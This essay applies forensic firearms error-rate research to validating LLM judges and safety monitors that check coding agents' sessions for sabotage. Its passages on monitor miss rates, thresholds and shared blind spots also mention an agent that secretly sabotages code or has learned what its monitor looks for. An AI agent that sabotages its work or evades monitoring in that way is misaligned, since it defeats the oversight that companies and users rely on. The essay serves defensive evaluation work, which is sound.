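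Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, describe a large study by the FBI Laboratory. In each comparison, an examiner looked at one questioned bullet or cartridge case and two fired from a known gun, and decided whether the same gun had fired all three. The 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons. The researchers chose guns and ammunition that would make the task hard, and not every questioned item had a match. For bullets, leaving out unsuitable items and unclear answers, the results were:

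| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| Different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |

Examiners wrongly identified 20 of the 2,842 pairs from different guns, or 0.7%. But they answered "inconclusive" for 65% of those pairs, and the error rate depends on how one counts these answers. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, set out four rules. Applied to the different-gun row above, they give:

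| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 / 2,842 | 0.7% |
| Ignored | 20 / 981 | 2.0% |
| Half wrong | (20 + 930.5) / 2,842 | 33% |
| Wrong | 1,881 / 2,842 | 66% |

Monson and colleagues defend the first rule. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so the answer can't be false, and some bullets carry too few marks to support a conclusion. The statistician Maria Cuellar disagrees, saying in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) that a student who wrote "inconclusive" on her exam would get no credit.

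Luby and Kadane try to divide the responsibility for inconclusive answers between examiners and test items. If eight examiners each judge four items, a quarter of the answers could be inconclusive because two examiners always answer "inconclusive", or because all eight give that answer on the same item. The cause is the examiners in the first case and the item in the second. Luby and Kadane used a model much like the Rasch model from educational testing. For examiners who sometimes ruled out a match from fine marks, they attributed 87% of the inconclusive answers on bullets from different guns to the examiners. Counting those answers as failures raises this group's failure rate from 0.8% to 51%. In an older fingerprint study, the examiners' share was only 20%, and the failure rate for prints from different fingers rose from 0.1% to 4.2%.

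Researchers at NIST recommend publishing the whole table. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* that a method that always answers "inconclusive" never makes an error but is useless. They also discuss a proposal to divide how often an answer occurs for true matches by how often it occurs for non-matches. In the FBI study, an identification was about 109 times as common for bullets from the same gun as for bullets from different guns, while an inconclusive answer was 0.31 times as common. "Inconclusive" was therefore evidence against a match, by a factor of about three. Luby and Kadane cite a report that prosecutors may use inconclusive answers as evidence of guilt.

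A monitor that can answer "unsure" needs the same table, with one row for sessions that contain misbehaviour and another for sessions that don't. Otherwise its developer can lower the published error rate by making the monitor answer "unsure" more often.

Even a full table describes only one set of items and one group of examiners. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, discuss a commercial proficiency test from 2023 in which none of the questioned bullets matched. Examiners wrongly reported a match in 19% of their answers, not counting one easy item, compared with 0.7% in the FBI study. Some had assumed that there had to be a match. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons (2024)* goes further, concluding that firearms examiners' error rates remain unknown.

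Examiners usually know they are taking a test, which makes validation difficult. The Houston Forensic Science Center slipped mock evidence into ordinary casework, but a few examiners recognised it, one by the smell of the gun. According to an analysis described by Undark, examiners who recognised a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". Only 11 examiners took part in each kind of test, other researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation.

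A safety team can copy Houston's method by planting sessions with known misbehaviour in a monitor's normal traffic. Swofford and colleagues distinguish how well a method performs from whether the analyst followed it in a particular case. Whether the method was followed is hard to establish for a person looking through a microscope, but easier to check for an LLM judge, because an engineer can look up the model version, the prompt and the complete input.

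### From "no problem found" to a decision

*The Neglected Error (2024)* points out that an examiner who concluded that every pair of bullets came from different guns would never report a false match. Likewise, a monitor that always reports "no problem found" would never raise a false alarm. If a monitor gives this verdict on a coding agent's session, what would justify the company in adding the agent's code to its product without anyone reading it?

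Educational testing has a method for such questions, which Kane (2013) describes at length in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. The method validates a particular interpretation and use of a score, not the test itself. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* describes two steps. The first is to state what the score is supposed to mean and list every inference between the score and the decision. The second is to examine the evidence for each inference. The company's claim would be, "The agent did not sabotage its work in this session, so we can use the code without human review." *Validation of educational assessments* divides the steps from a performance to a decision into four inferences, which fit the monitor with small changes.

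The company first infers that the verdict correctly records whether the session contained what the monitor was asked to look for. This assumes that the log contains everything the agent did and that all of it reached the monitor. Engineers can check the log against the computer's own records, and reviewers can check the verdict by applying the monitor's instructions to the same sessions. A single bug could make the inference wrong, for example if the software cuts off long logs and records any unreadable answer as "no problem found".

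Another inference is that the monitor would give the same verdict if someone ran it again or reworded its instructions. The company can test this by doing both. If the monitor flags the session under two wordings out of five, the company has no settled verdict to rely on.

The hardest step is usually inferring what the agent did from the monitor's verdict. The company needs to know how often the monitor misses sabotage in sessions like this one, which is generally unknown in ordinary use. Planting known cases of sabotage and auditing unflagged sessions both help estimate it. That evidence would become less reliable if the agent ran on a new model, attempted a kind of sabotage the tests didn't include, or had learned what the monitor looks for.

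The company still has to justify acting on the verdict. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 sessions contain sabotage, and the monitor misses 30% of these and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. It passes 30 bad sessions and 9,405 good ones, so 0.32% of the sessions it passes contain sabotage, compared with 1% of all sessions. "No problem found" reduces the odds of sabotage by a factor of about three, as much as an inconclusive answer reduced the odds of a match in the FBI study. Passing 30 bad sessions may be tolerable if the code runs a cafeteria menu, but if it controls access to customers' bank accounts, the decision inference fails even though the other three hold.

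Kane warns that strong evidence for one inference in an argument can't make up for weak evidence for another. A thousand reruns of the monitor would support the second inference but not the third. *When benchmark inferences do not compose (2026)*, which applies his method to AI evaluation, adds that different people often produce the evidence for different inferences. The monitor's vendor might measure the miss rate on short sessions with obvious sabotage, while the company needs it for long sessions with subtle sabotage. Each study could be sound and the argument would still have a gap, because the vendor's miss rate may not hold for the company's sessions.

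*The interpretation-use argument* reports that critics have called Kane's approach impractical because it is so flexible. *The Benchmarking Epistemology (2025)* notes that more general inferences need more evidence, so a company can reduce the work of validation by claiming less. The claim "The monitor found none of six listed actions in this log" needs little beyond the first inference, and a reviewer could use it to decide which session to read next.

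### Documentation cards for judges

Much of this evidence gets lost because nobody writes it down. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) proposes five cards with 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM as a judge. The cards cover the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up, and the evaluation of the judge itself. Some questions ask for details such as the model version, the date of access and the full prompt. Others ask what the criteria miss, whose values they contain, and whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all.

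The cards would catch several of the faults described above. A team has to define what it is judging before it chooses a judge. It also has to report the other prompts and models it tried, which makes it harder to publish only the most flattering result. Chehbouni and colleagues also object to the common assumption that earlier studies have validated a judge for every new task.

But none of the 45 questions explicitly requires a stated uncertainty, a miss rate or a decision threshold. A team could report the first two under the questions about validity, reliability and metrics, and one question covers the harm that could come from decisions based on the results. But a team could also answer every question while reporting only an average agreement of 85%, and leave out that the judge misses half of the dangerous cases. Cards for safety monitors could usefully add the full table of verdicts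 against known outcomes, with intervals, and the action that follows from each verdict. The cards also lack a question about who authorised the judge, and for which use.

### Moving the threshold

Laboratories have to act on uncertain results too, for instance when they declare that a product meets a legal limit. Under ISO/IEC 17025, as NIST (2018) summarises, they must document and apply a decision rule that accounts for the risk of a wrong decision, unless a customer, law or regulation has already settled this. JCGM 106, a guide to conformity assessment, describes how to build measurement uncertainty into such a rule. The laboratory moves the acceptance limit away from the legal limit by a margin called a guard band, commonly twice the standard uncertainty.

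Suppose a company will release a model only if it complies with at most 5% of dangerous requests. A judge, after correction for its error rates, puts the rate at 4.2%. If errors follow a normal curve and nothing else is known about the rate, the uncertainty makes the following difference:

| Standard uncertainty (points) | Guard band (points) | Highest estimate that passes | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5%, given an estimate of 4.2% |
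|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.2% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0% | 21% |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0% | 34% |
| 3.0 | 6.0 | none | 39% |

With an uncertainty of 0.4 points, the model just passes. With 1 point it fails, although the estimate is the same. With 3 points no model could pass, since the estimate would have to be below zero, and the company needs a better judge or more labels before it can use this test at all. (The last two rows are rough, because a rate can't be negative and the normal curve ignores this.)

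A guard band protects whoever would be harmed by a wrong pass, but it increases the risk to whoever would be harmed by a wrong failure. A rule can also favor passing. In one of European Accreditation's examples, a metal bar may contain at most 32% cobalt, and the laboratory measures 34% but passes it because the agreed rule allows results up to three percentage points over the limit. A developer and a regulator might well disagree about which error a safety test should guard against more, so they should agree on the rule before they see the result.

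For single sessions, a monitor can have two thresholds, so that the system allows sessions with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the rest to a person. When the monitor's error rates are poorly known, the middle band should be wider, though this takes more reviewing time. The company should also record any change to the thresholds. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* argues that forensic examiners who adjust their threshold from case to case should at least disclose it, so that others can judge the risk of error. Likewise, a company that raises its blocking threshold in the week before a launch should tell its safety reviewers.

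When nobody can state an uncertainty, the company can't calculate a guard band. It can still let the monitor add precautions, but never remove them. A flag sends a session to a reviewer, while "no problem found" doesn't cancel a review that would otherwise take place. In effect, the company assumes that the monitor misses everything. It can accept unread code only if it would do so even without a monitor, with sabotage in 1% of sessions. Otherwise, it should review the code or limit the damage the code can do.

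### When several judges agree

A team that can't measure one judge's errors can ask several judges, but any errors they all share will remain. Suppose three monitors each miss 30% of sabotage. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of cases. Now suppose none of them can detect 20% of cases, perhaps because the log doesn't record the relevant action, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each monitor still misses 30% overall, but all three miss 20.2% of cases, and adding more monitors of the same kind can't bring that below 20%.

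Human panels can also agree on a wrong answer. Monson and colleagues mention a palm print study in which an examiner's identification contradicted the consensus in 45 cases, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of them. The 2023 bullet test counted "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer, at just under half, although the bullets came from different guns. LLM judges were also nearly unanimous and mostly wrong on some altered requests.

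Agreement among LLM judges also reveals little about whether people would find a case clear. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 17 open models rated 1,600 news summaries that eight people had already rated for coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency with the source. The study used a statistical model to adjust for strict and lenient raters, and treated a case as hard for a group when that group's ratings differed greatly from the statistical model's predictions. The rank correlation between the LLMs' and people's estimates was 0.37 for quality but only 0.09 for hardness. When the larger LLMs were compared with the three human experts, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09.

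On coherence, more cases were hard for people than for the models (57% versus 35%), but on consistency with the source, fewer were (51% versus 75%). A team that sends cases to people only when its model judges disagree would therefore miss many that people find doubtful. The study used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and looked only at summaries, so the pattern may differ for stronger judges and for safety.

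A second opinion adds most when it draws on different information. One monitor could read the agent's written reasoning while another checks which files changed, so an action the reasoning omits may still show up in the files. The second judge also shouldn't see the first one's verdict. Scurich and Albright report a study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. In the 2023 test, a colleague who knew the first examiner's conclusion confirmed at least one false match.

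The team can check whether its judges are independent enough by giving them 100 planted cases of sabotage and counting the cases that all of them miss. If three judges miss 30 cases each and their errors are independent, all three should miss about three of the same cases. If the actual number is 20, the team should read those 20 sessions before it adds a fourth judge.
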